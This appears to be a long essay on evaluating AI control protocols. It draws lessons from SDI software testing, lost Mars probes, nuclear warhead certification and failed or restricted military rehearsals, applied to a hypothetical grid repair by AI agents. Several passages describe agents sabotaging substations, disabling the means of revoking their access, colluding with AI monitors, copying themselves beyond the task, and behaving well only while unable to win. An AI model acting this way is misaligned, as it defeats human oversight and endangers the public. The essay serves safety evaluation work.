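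They pointed out that the United States relied on its nuclear missile force even though nobody could test that at full scale either. One reason was that each missile works independently, so if a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 test flights, planners can expect about 80% of such missiles to do so in a war. The other reason was that the United States had bombers and submarines as well as land-based missiles, so a Soviet countermeasure against one would leave the others.

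A little statistics shows how much depends on the missiles failing separately. If each of $n$ missiles hits with probability $p$, the expected number of hits is $np$. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number is likely to stray from the expected one, is

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two missiles' results and the square brackets hold the design effect from the previous section. For 1,000 missiles with $p = 0.8$, the expected number of hits is always 800. If $\rho$ is 0, the standard deviation is about 13, and the actual number will almost certainly fall within 40 of the expected one. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 127. If $\rho$ is 1, either every missile hits or none does, and a commander who planned for 800 is wrong in both cases.

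The Eastport Study Group wanted a defence that engineers could scale up in the same way. The contractors' designs relied on close coordination, for instance to keep two weapons from firing at the same missile. The group found that this coordination improved performance by only about 20%, while it could make the system much harder to test. Computer systems with many interacting parts often run perfectly under a light load and then fail under a heavy one, when delays and faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. So the group proposed giving up most of the coordination. Satellites would form battle groups that could fight largely by themselves, and engineers would infer the whole system's performance from tests of small parts of it.

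This answers a good part of Parnas's objection, because it reduces how much of the system nobody can test. His point about the enemy still holds. Battle groups with the same software would share its mistakes, so a new kind of decoy that fooled one group would probably fool them all. $\rho$ might look close to 0 in peacetime tests but be close to 1 on the day of the attack. Diversity protects the nuclear force against this, but the battle groups would have much less of it.

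The two sides also assumed different goals. Parnas asked whether the software could make nuclear missiles obsolete, as the President wanted. The Eastport group had in mind a defence good enough that no Soviet planner could count on a successful attack, which is possible even if some warheads get through. An AI agent on the power grid might also hold back if it had something to lose and expected the safeguards to catch it. That would make an attempt less likely, but it would not change $q$, the chance that the safeguards fail once an attempt is under way.

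### What Congress's advisers concluded

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to study SDI, including the software. Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the Eastport group, both sat on the study's advisory panel. The resulting report, *SDI* (1988), mostly agreed with Parnas. It described a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system would fail catastrophically the first and presumably only time it was used in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance, a threshold it acknowledged was arbitrary.

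The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically. The Office of Technology Assessment's actual finding was weaker. The Office had not said that failure was more likely than not, and it gave no numerical probability.

It did explain why a number would be hard to get. Test inputs have to represent real use, and for missile defence that would mean knowing the enemy's weapons and countermeasures in advance, which Parnas said was impossible.

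Past tests of missile defences had been far smaller than a real attack. For Safeguard, an earlier American system, testers installed a version at the Kwajalein missile range in the Pacific and fired one or two missiles at it at a time, whereas a Soviet attack could have involved thousands of warheads. Flight tests were also expensive. Testing the software of a single Navy aircraft, the A-7, cost about $300,000, so testers could fly only a few scenarios. They could simulate much larger attacks on a computer, but a simulator is also a program, and showing that it is accurate can be as difficult as showing that the defence software works.

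Extra safeguards can introduce new faults. The space shuttle had four identical flight computers that voted on critical calculations, and a fifth that ran a different program in case the other four failed. Twenty minutes before one early launch, the backup program failed to synchronise with the others, and NASA had to postpone the flight. The grid's control protocol could cause a similar problem. If the system that grants and revokes permissions crashed during a repair, it could leave a substation only partly patched. The red team's score would not include that failure because no agent had attacked.

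SDI officials replied that adequate testing would be possible and that the United States had deployed other weapons without testing them as complete systems. They cited the Minuteman missile and Aegis, the Navy's ship-defence system. Minuteman supports the Eastport group's argument more than it supports SDI in general, because each missile can do its job without the others. Aegis is a closer comparison, but the Office thought it differed too much from a full-scale missile defence to serve as a model. It also noted that large software systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after long use and many modifications. The United States never built the full system, so the argument was never settled in practice.

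### Two Mars probes

Yudkowsky (2026) makes a similar argument about superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human) in a May 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He argues that some projects are hard because people get only one try at them, and that clever engineering can reduce this difficulty but never remove it. Two of his examples are spacecraft that NASA sent to Mars.

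The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio, since no technician could visit it. In November 1982 NASA sent an update to protect the battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

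Viking 1 is more useful as an example of an error that destroys the means of correcting errors than as an example of a failed first try, since the lander had already worked for six years. The grid operator counts on being able to revoke an agent's access if something looks wrong. An agent that disabled the access system would remove that option, so the red team should attack the means of stopping the repair as well as the repair itself.

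NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded. As Yudkowsky points out, NASA knew the relevant physics and chemistry extremely well, had experience from earlier probes, and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber. But no test on Earth could reproduce a launch followed by eleven months of weightlessness.

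He expects people to object that these projects are not really one-shot because engineers get many tries at the parts, and he calls this a fallacy of composition. A shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders cannot restart the company if it runs out of money. In 1940 France could lose any number of soldiers without losing the war, but it had only one chance to stop the German invasion. Similarly, engineers repairing the grid could undo most of their 20,000 changes if they caught a mistake, but they could not undo a long national blackout.

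Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence poses a further difficulty that NASA did not have. Researchers can learn only from experiments they survive, so they have to experiment on AIs that could not defeat humanity. An AI that reasons well will know that it could not win, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave once it could. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

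### How much practice carries over

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that some things have to go right the first time but doubts that this alone is a reason to worry. He points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water has one try at not swallowing deadly poison, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get complicated things right on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, usually by practising in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. So the worrying claim is that nobody can learn enough about a dangerous AI from safer cases, and this claim needs its own argument.

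Readers of Yudkowsky's essay reached much the same point in the comments. His defenders said he had never claimed that experiments with weaker AIs teach researchers nothing, only that they do not teach enough. One critic replied that the risk at each level of AI capability depends heavily on earlier work with weaker systems, and that the value of this work depends on how much time is available, how well people use that time and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Another commenter called the disagreement quantitative and thought the essay did nothing to determine the quantities.

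That criticism seems right. Mars Observer shows that a well-tested machine can fail in conditions its testers could not reproduce, but a list of lost probes cannot show how often this happens because it leaves out the probes that arrived. Parnas's argument is more specific. He named the conditions under which software copes with damage and explained why missile defence lacked each one, so an engineer can check whether a different project meets them.

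Carlsmith also asks whether a first critical try has to happen at all. He ties the idea to the first time AIs could disempower all of humanity if they tried, because from then on people depend on the AIs' motives. That could come about in several ways, each with a smaller counterpart on the grid.

| Type of advantage | For humanity as a whole | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | One agent could black out the country |
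| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over by working together, and they are able to do so | Several agents, perhaps with the AI monitors, could cause the blackout together |
| Short-term correlation | AIs that sought power separately, but at around the same time, would disempower people | Agents at many substations attack during the same storm without any contact |
| Long-term correlation | The same thing happens over a longer period | Agents attack on different days, and the damage builds up faster than engineers can repair it |

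Carlsmith thinks people can and should try to prevent the unilateral case by keeping any single AI from becoming powerful enough to succeed alone. The grid operator can do this by giving each agent access to only one substation at a time. The coordination case is harder to prevent, partly because people will probably use some AIs to guard against others. An operator who relies on AI monitors to restrain the agents has to consider what would happen if the monitors helped the agents instead. Cutting the channels AIs could use to plan together would reduce that risk, but they could still act separately for the same reason.

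Suppose that a national blackout requires at least 20 substations to fail at once, and that each of 100 agents has a 3% chance of causing a failure at its own substation. If the agents' results are independent, the chance of 20 or more failures is about two in a hundred billion. But if the agents are copies of one model, and a storm gives them all the same opportunity, the chance could be close to 3%. Splitting the work among many agents therefore protects the country only to the extent that their failures are not correlated. A red team can look for this correlation by attacking many simulated substations at once. Attacking them one by one would measure only the 3% chance of failure at each substation.

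### Checking the real equipment without the real event

People who have only one try at something can still check some things in the real setting without using up that try. Suppose someone has to roll a ball down a ramp into a cup, once, in front of an audience in a hall. They could practise in a laboratory all week and still miss because the table in the hall is slightly tilted. A careful person would check that table first and perhaps roll the ball down part of the ramp there.

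The Eastport Study Group recommended a similar method, which it called in-line testing. Engineers would test the deployed satellites in orbit by sending simulated data to and from the sensors and weapons, so only the attack would be simulated.

A grid operator could do this before giving the agents permission to change anything. The monitors could run on live readings from the network, which would show how many false alarms real weather and demand produce. Testers could also add fake malicious changes to the queue that the engineers on duty are reviewing, while blocking those changes from reaching a substation. Suppose the engineers missed 9 of 15 fake changes chosen from attacks that the monitors had missed. That 60% miss rate is double the rate assumed in the first section, and it would raise the estimate of $q$ from 3% to 6%. With only 15 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the engineers'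 miss rate runs from about 32% to 84%, which puts $q$ between about 3% and 8% if the monitors' miss rate is exactly 10%. Even so, the operator would know before the repair began that 3% was probably too low.

Tests like these use the real network and staff, so their surroundings and safeguards are closer to those of the real event. They help less when the danger comes from a condition that exists only during the full event. NASA could not have found Mars Observer's leak by testing parts of the probe on the launch pad, because the vapours needed months in space to build up. Similarly, checking the engineers on the first day cannot show how tired they will be on the eighth, although testers could keep adding fake changes throughout the repair. The fake changes also represent only attacks that the testers thought of.

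### Which objections apply to the grid

Parnas's objection about unrealistic tests applies to the grid, but less severely than it did to SDI. Nobody can rehearse the whole repair, but the operator can test the parts in place. His objection about the enemy is also weaker here. The Soviet Union would have designed its missiles and decoys in secret, whereas the grid operator chooses the agents' tools, decides what they can see and change, and can give the red team a copy of the same model. But even after simulation and in-line testing, the operator cannot know whether that model could find an attack that the red team missed.

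The bigger difference is time. A missile defence has to keep working for 30 to 90 minutes, whatever goes wrong. The grid repair lasts ten days, and the operator can pause it to look into an alarm or strengthen a safeguard. The operator can also start with substations whose failure would do little harm. But each pause uses up some of the ten days, and if the operator changes a safeguard on day four, the red team will not have tested the new version. A hurried fix can also do more damage than the original fault, as Viking 1 shows.

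Yudkowsky's point about parts and wholes applies fully to the country that owns the grid, but less to everyone else. He notes that Mars Observer was a one-shot project for the people who had staked their careers on it, but not for humanity, which survived to learn from the loss. Nobody would be left to learn from an AI that killed everyone, but operators in other countries could learn from a failed grid repair and improve their own protocols.

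His argument that a weak AI may behave well because it cannot win is about the AI's motives. It gives the grid operator another reason not to assume that an attempt is unlikely, but it does not undermine a measurement of $q$ unless the red team relies on the model to attack as well as it can.

The argument applies much more fully to an AI that could take over. If an AI could defeat any safeguard people might put around it, $q$ would be 1, and the first section's bound on the chance of disaster would be no lower than the chance that the AI tries. Safety would then depend entirely on the AI's motives, which researchers would have had to judge from weaker systems or from tests in which it knew that it could not win. Yudkowsky worries most about this situation, which no control evaluation can make safe.

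The distinction helps the grid operator only if the repair is a limited task. Carlsmith warns that people may not know when a first critical try is happening. Agents that can rewrite software in thousands of substations might be able to copy themselves elsewhere or gain access to other systems, and a red team that scores only blackouts would miss this. The operator's safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the agents cannot do more than the repair requires.

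## How nuclear warheads are certified without explosive tests

When the Eastport Study Group proposed testing a missile defence in parts, it cited America's nuclear missiles, which planners trusted although nobody could launch the whole force as a test. At the time, engineers could still test individual warheads by exploding them underground. The United States began a unilateral moratorium on explosive nuclear tests in 1992, but it still relies on its warheads, so somebody has to judge without such tests whether they would work.

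Every year, the directors of the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories each write to the Secretary of Energy to say whether US nuclear weapons are safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume explosive tests in the following year to be sure. At Congress's request, the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, reviewed how the laboratories reach their answers and published its review in 2009.

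### The evidence that replaces a test

The laboratories start with a large archive of measurements from full nuclear explosions, which they can compare with their predictions. The United States set off more than half of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, which opposes renewed testing.

The rest of the evidence comes from work without nuclear explosions. The main chapter of the 2009 review, the National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, describes most of it. Inspectors check the stored weapons for signs of ageing. Engineers study how parts age, test some parts until they break, and investigate any significant defect. Physicists carry out experiments above ground. Simulation codes (computer models of the explosion) predict how a complete weapon would behave, and the experiments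 help show how far those predictions can be trusted. Experienced designers then weigh the results, and designers at a rival laboratory review their work.

None of these methods tests a complete weapon, and it isn't obvious how to combine their results. A worn part or a small disagreement between simulation and experiment might be harmless, or it might mean the weapon would fail. In 2001 the laboratories began using a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) to decide which. In 2006 GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that QMU had become the main method for certifying the stockpile.

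### Margins and uncertainties

A warhead has to get through a series of critical steps, and at each one some measurable quantity has to exceed a threshold. Let $V$ be the best estimate of that quantity under the least favourable conditions the weapon should have to cope with, and $T$ the best estimate of the threshold. The margin $M$ is the distance between them. The uncertainty $U$ is the sum of how much lower the quantity might really be ($U_V$) and how much higher the threshold might really be ($U_T$):

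$$M = V - T, \qquad U = U_V + U_T.$$

The laboratories want $M/U$ to exceed 1 at every step, which means the lowest credible performance, $V - U_V$, is above the highest credible threshold, $T + U_T$.

The backup battery in one of the grid's substations, for example, has to power the controls until a crew arrives. The engineers' best estimate is that the battery lasts 12 hours in very cold weather and the crew takes 8 to arrive, so $M$ is 4 hours. The battery might last 1.5 hours less than they think, and the crew might take an hour longer, so $U$ is 2.5 hours and $M/U$ is 1.6. In the worst credible case, the battery lasts 10.5 hours and the crew takes 9.

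Now suppose the battery loses 15 minutes of life each year. After six years $M$ has fallen to 2.5 hours and the ratio to 1, so the operator should replace the battery before then. The National Research Council thought the ratio was most useful for tracking how one system changes with age.

The laboratories look for a ratio significantly higher than 1, because their estimates of $U$ are themselves uncertain. They also have to work out how each step affects the next, since a step that barely succeeds may leave the following one with a smaller margin.

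### What the National Academies' review found

The Council called QMU "a sound and valuable framework". The laboratories had always paid attention to margins, and QMU had led them to put more effort into measuring uncertainties. It also helped them decide which research to fund. But the Council did not think QMU alone was enough to certify a warhead, and much of its criticism concerned $U$.

To begin with, the laboratories had not settled what $U$ meant. They generally intended it to cover the whole range of credible values, but they had no accepted rule on whether it stood for one standard deviation or two. The battery shows how much this matters. If the 1.5 hours and the 1 hour are each one standard deviation, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that the battery runs out too soon is

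$$P(\text{failure}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-4}{\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1^2}}\right) \approx 1.3\%,$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. If they are each two standard deviations, the chance is about one in 220,000. The ratio is 1.6 either way.

The laboratories estimated much of $U$ by running a simulation many times with slightly different inputs and recording how much the result changed. This measures how sensitive the code is to its inputs, but the code itself may be wrong. The Council noted that some physical processes were missing from the codes or only crudely represented, and that even the best supercomputers could not carry the calculations to full precision. (It was writing in 2009, so its remarks on computing power may be out of date.)

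To find the overall error, the laboratories compared simulations with measurements, often from the old explosive tests. They first adjusted settings in the code to fit the data. Four of these settings stood in for physics that nobody understood in detail, and the Council called them the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion. Because the code was tuned to match the old tests, it would probably predict a new test less accurately than it matches those.

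The Council pointed out that varying more of the uncertain inputs would almost certainly widen the range of results. An analyst who leaves out a source of uncertainty therefore gets a smaller $U$ and a better ratio.

The most serious omission is a failure nobody has thought of, since it contributes nothing to $U$. The Council listed such "unknown unknowns" among the difficult problems still to be resolved, and it found the laboratories' list of critical steps incomplete. A ratio well above 1 gives some protection if an unforeseen problem weakens a step on the list, but none if the weapon fails at a step that isn't on it.

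The laboratories relied on expert judgement to fill these gaps, and the Council expected this to continue for the foreseeable future. It also warned that the number of people with the necessary experience would fall unless the laboratories ran enough projects to train and retain them.

### Two meanings of 90%

The Council used an invented example to show that one probability can describe two different situations. In the first, manufacturing is uneven, so 90% of the devices will work and 10% will fail. In the second, the devices are all alike but contain a material with a property scientists are unsure about, so there is a 90% chance that every device works and a 10% chance that none does. Using two devices gives a 99% chance that at least one works in the first situation, but in the second the chance stays at 90% however many are used.

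The grid operator's 3% failure rate has the same ambiguity. It might mean that 3% of attacks get through more or less at random, in which case an agent that makes ten attempts has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Or it might mean a 3% chance of a flaw that lets every attack through, in which case ten attempts are no more dangerous than one, and a single test attack would reveal the flaw. In practice, a flaw is likely to let through only one kind of attack, and the red team will find the flaw only if it tries that kind.

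The Council recommended that the laboratories consider reporting the two sorts of uncertainty separately. It borrowed this practice from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to study rare accidents for which they have little data. An operator could separately report how often attacks succeed if the protocol works as designed and how likely the protocol is to have a basic flaw.

### Review by a rival laboratory

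Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear explosives, so each has people who can follow the other's reasoning in detail. A rival also has a reason to look for mistakes that a colleague might be reluctant to raise.

But the two laboratories did not always measure the same thing. In 2006, GAO recommended that the NNSA (the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories) ensure that all three laboratories agreed on a technical approach to QMU. According to GAO, the NNSA objected to some of the recommendations and complained that it had received no credit for its success so far, but agreed that it needed to manage the method's development better. Three years later, the Council was still urging the two design laboratories to work together on a comprehensive list of critical steps.

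If both laboratories used the same code, tuned to the same tests, the second opinion would repeat the first one's errors, much as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. The laboratories would do better to agree on definitions, so that others can compare their results, but keep their calculations separate.

### The dispute over resuming explosive tests

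In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), a policy brief, notes that Russia had just announced tests of two new delivery systems, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosive tests. A few days after Trump's announcement, Fortune (2025) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had ruled out nuclear explosions and described the planned work as system tests.

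The State Department then took a different position. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reported in February that Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw had said the United States was ready to carry out small explosive tests to match alleged secret tests by China and Russia. American officials say China conducted one in June 2020. The Arms Control Association replies that nobody has independently confirmed the accusations and that seismic data on the 2020 event are inconclusive. In August, Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reported that Yeaw was still citing the suspected Chinese tests to justify preparations.

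This official case is about keeping level with rivals, not about any finding that American warheads have stopped working. An article published by AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, calls the benefits of new explosive tests marginal. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists also object that other countries would follow the American example and get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States already has data from over a thousand explosions, so it would learn less from another test than countries with less data would.

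In late 2026 it was still unclear whether countries would resume explosive nuclear tests. On 30 September the NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of other countries' nuclear tests. In October, Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reported that American and Chinese officials had held informal talks about visiting each other's nuclear sites. On 15 November Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy, urged the nuclear powers to keep to their testing moratoria. According to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026), he thought it too optimistic to rule out new tests altogether and said Russia would respond in proportion if another country tested first.

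### What the grid operator could borrow

Much of this method would work for a control protocol. The operator can separately test the AI monitors, the human reviewers and the system that revokes permissions, and can copy the practice of testing parts until they break. If a monitor has stopped 300 attacks, its threshold lies beyond those attacks, but nobody knows how far. To measure the margin, the testers have to keep making the attacks harder until the monitor fails.

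Surveillance also applies to AI control, because reviewers get worse as they tire, much as batteries deteriorate. Suppose the protocol is acceptable only if engineers catch at least half of the attacks that reach them, and on the first day they catch 70% of the fake attacks that testers add to the queue. The margin is 20 percentage points. If the testers used 56 fake attacks, the 95% uncertainty is about 12 points, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is about 1.7. When the engineers catch only 62%, the ratio falls to about 1, and the operator could decide in advance to pause the repair at that point.

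A second organisation could also review the protocol with its own red team, and estimate $q$ before seeing the first team's figure. Los Alamos and Livermore work for the same government, which can let each see the other's secrets, but competing AI companies would have to agree to show each other their models and safeguards, or trust an outside body with them. The directors' letters would be easier to copy, by requiring a named person to state in writing whether the existing evidence was good enough and whether anything short of a full trial could improve it.

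### Three things that warheads have and AI lacks

The physics of a warhead stays the same, so measurements from the 1970s are still relevant. The warhead's parts age slowly enough for a yearly assessment. But results from a control evaluation go out of date whenever a developer updates the model, gives it new tools or changes a monitor.

The archive is even harder to replace. The Council wrote that comparison with experiment is the only connection between a simulation and reality. Weapons scientists can check their codes against complete explosions, but the grid operator has no record of real AI sabotage attempts to compare with the red team's simulated ones. The operator can find out how results vary among simulated attacks, but not how far all of those attacks differ from a real one.

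Even the archive of past tests is a limited guide to a new design. Congress also asked the National Research Council whether QMU could help the laboratories assess a proposed replacement warhead and so make new explosive tests less likely. The Council's main chapter explains that predictions beyond past experience are difficult in general because it is unclear how to estimate a simulation's accuracy for an experiment that nobody has done, or how to tell whether a new case is close enough to the old ones, so experts have to judge. An operator planning a decisive task faces the same problem without a thousand earlier cases to guide the judgement.

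Finally, a warhead does not adapt to its examiners or try to fail. The 1.3% chance that the battery would run out too soon depends on a weak battery and a late crew being independent. A saboteur would choose the substation with the weakest battery, wait for the coldest night and delay the crew. When an adversary can make several things go wrong together, a bell curve is no longer a safe description of the uncertainty, and $U$ has to cover the worst combination the adversary could cause.

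### What a margin could mean for a safeguard

One way to give a control protocol a margin is to measure how much help a red team needs to defeat it. This could be the number of practice attacks it needs on the exact protocol, with feedback after each. Suppose red teams start to succeed unacceptably often after about 200 practice attacks, and the real agents are likely to know about as much as 20 would teach them, so $M$ is 180. A quicker red team might need 60 fewer attacks, and the agents might have learned as much from reading about the protocol as another 60 would teach them, so $U$ is 120 and $M/U$ is 1.5.

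Parnas objected that a successful software test gives little evidence about similar cases. His objection applies less here, because attackers can ignore any help they don't want.

To count help as a margin against a more skilful attacker, testers would need to know how much help makes up for how much skill. They could roughly estimate this by comparing models. If an older model with 200 practice attacks does as well as a newer one with 50, the extra practice has made up for the difference between those two models on this protocol. Applying the same rate to a model more capable than either would be an extrapolation. No amount of practice helps a team that never thinks of the right attack, or one whose rules forbid it to use what it has learned.

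The operator can get a sounder margin from the network itself. Suppose engineers estimate that a national blackout requires the loss of 20 substations at once, even if the agents choose the most important ones. The operator lets agents work on only 8 at a time, so $M$ is 12. In a heatwave the loss of 14 might be enough, and a permissions error might let the agents reach 11. These differences of 6 and 3 add up to a $U$ of 9, so the ratio $M/U$ is 1.3. The figure of 14 depends on the physics of electricity, which does not change when an agent studies it, and engineers can check their model of the network against records of past outages. The figure of 11 is less secure because it depends on software that the agents might bypass.

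## What mock-ups and restricted red teams left out of two raids and a war game

The directors of the nuclear laboratories vouch for complete weapons after testing only their parts. In April 1980, American commanders likewise vouched for a hostage rescue plan after testing only its parts. Iranian militants had held the staff of the US embassy in Tehran since the previous November. A failed raid would alert the captors, so the commanders could count on only one chance.

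The plan was for eight helicopters to fly nearly 600 nautical miles by night from an aircraft carrier to Desert One, a site in the Iranian desert. There they would refuel from C-130 transport planes, pick up the ground troops and go on towards Tehran. The mission needed six working helicopters at Desert One. One crew abandoned its helicopter after a warning of rotor-blade failure, another turned back in a dust cloud, and a third arrived with a broken hydraulic pump. With five working helicopters left, the commander called off the raid. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a C-130, killing eight crew members.

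### The rehearsal that the Iran rescue never had

Six senior officers, led by retired Admiral James Holloway, reviewed the attempt in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980). They judged the preparation adequate except that the whole force had never rehearsed the final plan together. Units trained at sites scattered across the United States, but parts of the force practised every segment of the plan jointly, and the commanders grew more confident with each exercise. In the last two weeks they checked the refuelling once more, with one C-130 and four helicopters.

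The units trained separately, so their coordination was largely untested. A senior Marine officer believed he was in charge of the helicopter force during the preparations, but the task force's commander may have thought otherwise. Helicopter and C-130 crews did not always discuss a joint exercise together, and some C-130 crews flew home and sent in their comments instead. Holloway's group thought a full rehearsal would probably have exposed such weaknesses in command.

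The helicopter that turned back shows how much such a connection could matter. Its pilot gave up a few minutes from the edge of the dust because several of his instruments had failed. He later said he would have carried on if he had known the air at Desert One was clear, but nobody told him because the crews were keeping strict radio silence. One more working helicopter would have allowed the mission to continue.

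But a rehearsal would not necessarily have included the dust. The planners had neither defined nor tested the worst visibility in which the helicopters could do the job. Eight helicopters looked like enough on paper. If each had an independent 10% chance of dropping out, at least six would remain 96% of the time. If each had a 25% chance, that would fall to 68%. The failures were also not independent, because a dust cloud affects every helicopter that flies into it.

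The commanders had avoided a full rehearsal mainly to preserve secrecy, since the raid depended on surprise. For the same reason, they decided against a separate group to criticise the plan, and as far as the reviewers could tell, nobody issued a final written version. Holloway's group thought the planners could have relaxed the secrecy slightly, but admitted that this was easy to say in hindsight and that the secret had held. They also wrote that even all their proposals together could not have guaranteed success. William Odom, of the National Security Council staff, was harsher in *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, telling the President's national security adviser that the evidence led to "devastating conclusions" about the Joint Chiefs' ability to plan such operations.

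The grid operator faces a similar choice. Separating the monitoring staff, the reviewers and the people who control permissions makes it harder for an agent to learn how the whole protocol works, but it also gives the staff less practice working together. Suppose the monitors raise an alarm within two minutes, an engineer decides what to do within ten, and the permissions system cuts off an agent within one. Each part passes its own test, so the operator expects to stop an attack within 13 minutes. But if the alarm goes to an engineer whose shift has just ended, stopping the attack might take an hour. The operator would discover this delay only by running a drill from the first alarm to the loss of access.

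### A fence in place of a wall

Even a full-size rehearsal can omit something important. In May 2011 American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in a raid on his compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to press accounts, they had practised on a full-size mock-up with chain-link fencing where the real compound had high, solid walls. During the raid, one of their helicopters lost lift while hovering over the compound, and its pilot had to crash-land.

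A helicopter stays up by pushing air down. Over the mock-up, that air could escape through the fence. The real compound's solid walls reportedly trapped it, so some of it circulated back into the rotor from above. A rotor produces less lift in air that is already moving down. According to the same accounts, the night was warmer than expected, which also reduces lift, so the walls may not be the whole explanation.

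The builders probably made this mistake because they were thinking mainly of soldiers on foot, who needed to learn the distances, the positions of the doors and what they could see from each corner. For that purpose, a fence marks the edge of a courtyard as well as a wall does, and it is cheaper and quicker to put up. But the material mattered for the aircraft. A pilot might have mentioned it if asked "What in this place affects how you fly?", but would have said yes if asked whether the mock-up was the right size.

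More practice would not have exposed the mistake, because the helicopters flew normally over the fence every time. It would only have made the commandos more confident. The raid still succeeded, partly because its planners had reportedly kept reserve helicopters nearby. A reserve can make up for an unforeseen problem if the same problem does not also disable the reserve.

The grid's test network could have a flaw like the chain-link fence in the raid mock-up. Suppose it accepts the same commands as a real substation but responds instantly, whereas old equipment takes several seconds. Engineers checking whether a repair works would see no difference. But a monitor that uses timing to match each command with its effect might match commands with the wrong effects on the real grid, and miss an attack it had caught in every test. So the operator should ask the repair engineers whether the simulation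 looks right, and also ask the people responsible for each safeguard what it depends on.

### A war game that the red team won too early

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. The war game Millennium Challenge 2002 used the same colours. It cost $250 million, involved about 13,500 people and combined computer simulation with real troops at nine sites. The US military ran it to test new ideas about fighting quickly with superior information. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led Red, which represented a hostile power in the Persian Gulf in 2007.

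Blue issued an ultimatum and moved its fleet into the Gulf, so Van Riper's Red force attacked first. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which draws on interviews with senior people on both sides, describes missiles launched from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. Red had sent sensitive orders by courier and signalled to its aircraft with lights, so Blue had few radio messages to intercept. Within about ten minutes, Red had sunk 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers refloated most of them and continued the game.

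General Buck Kernan, whose Joint Forces Command ran the exercise, explained the defeat in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The real ships taking part off the American coast had to stay in set training lanes. The simulation copied their positions, which put the virtual fleet within sight of the enemy's shore instead of over the horizon. Technicians had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because the defences kept firing at civilian traffic.

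Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), gives a different impression. The Pentagon released part of it after an eleven-year wait (National Security Archive, 2024). Van Riper wrote that the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because Blue needed the rest to continue. He also reported a simulation fault that had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer removed every hit by those missiles and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer. This correction does not address Kernan's point about the fleet's position. Together, the two accounts leave it unclear whether a real fleet would have survived.

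The restrictions that followed are easier to assess. Van Riper recorded them one by one:

- Red could not start fights at night. Blue could, after the controllers had changed the rules twice in two days.
- From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's chief of staff. Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them.
- The director forbade Red to use chemical weapons, which were central to its strategy.
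- When Blue lacked the strength to capture four islands, the controllers had Red's troops surrender on two of them.
- Blue could not find Red's commander in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his location each day until a planned raid killed him.

Blue also fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

Kernan had practical reasons for some of this. He had the large transport planes for only 36 hours. In a war, his troops would have waited for poison gas to clear or landed somewhere else, but the exercise had neither the time nor the space. He denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance, though he wished he had never promised "free play".

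In its final report, his command, U.S. Joint Forces Command, admitted more than he did. Zenko quotes a passage acknowledging that the controllers had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory. The report's opening summary still calls the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of the new ideas so far. According to Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the report also described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

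Van Riper was not a neutral witness, because he already distrusted the ideas under test and saw the game from Red's side. For example, he complained that Blue had made almost no attempt at propaganda, but controllers later told him that Blue had made many attempts that never reached Red. The official report does support him on the central point, that Blue did not beat an enemy that was free to adapt.

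### What a restricted test can still show

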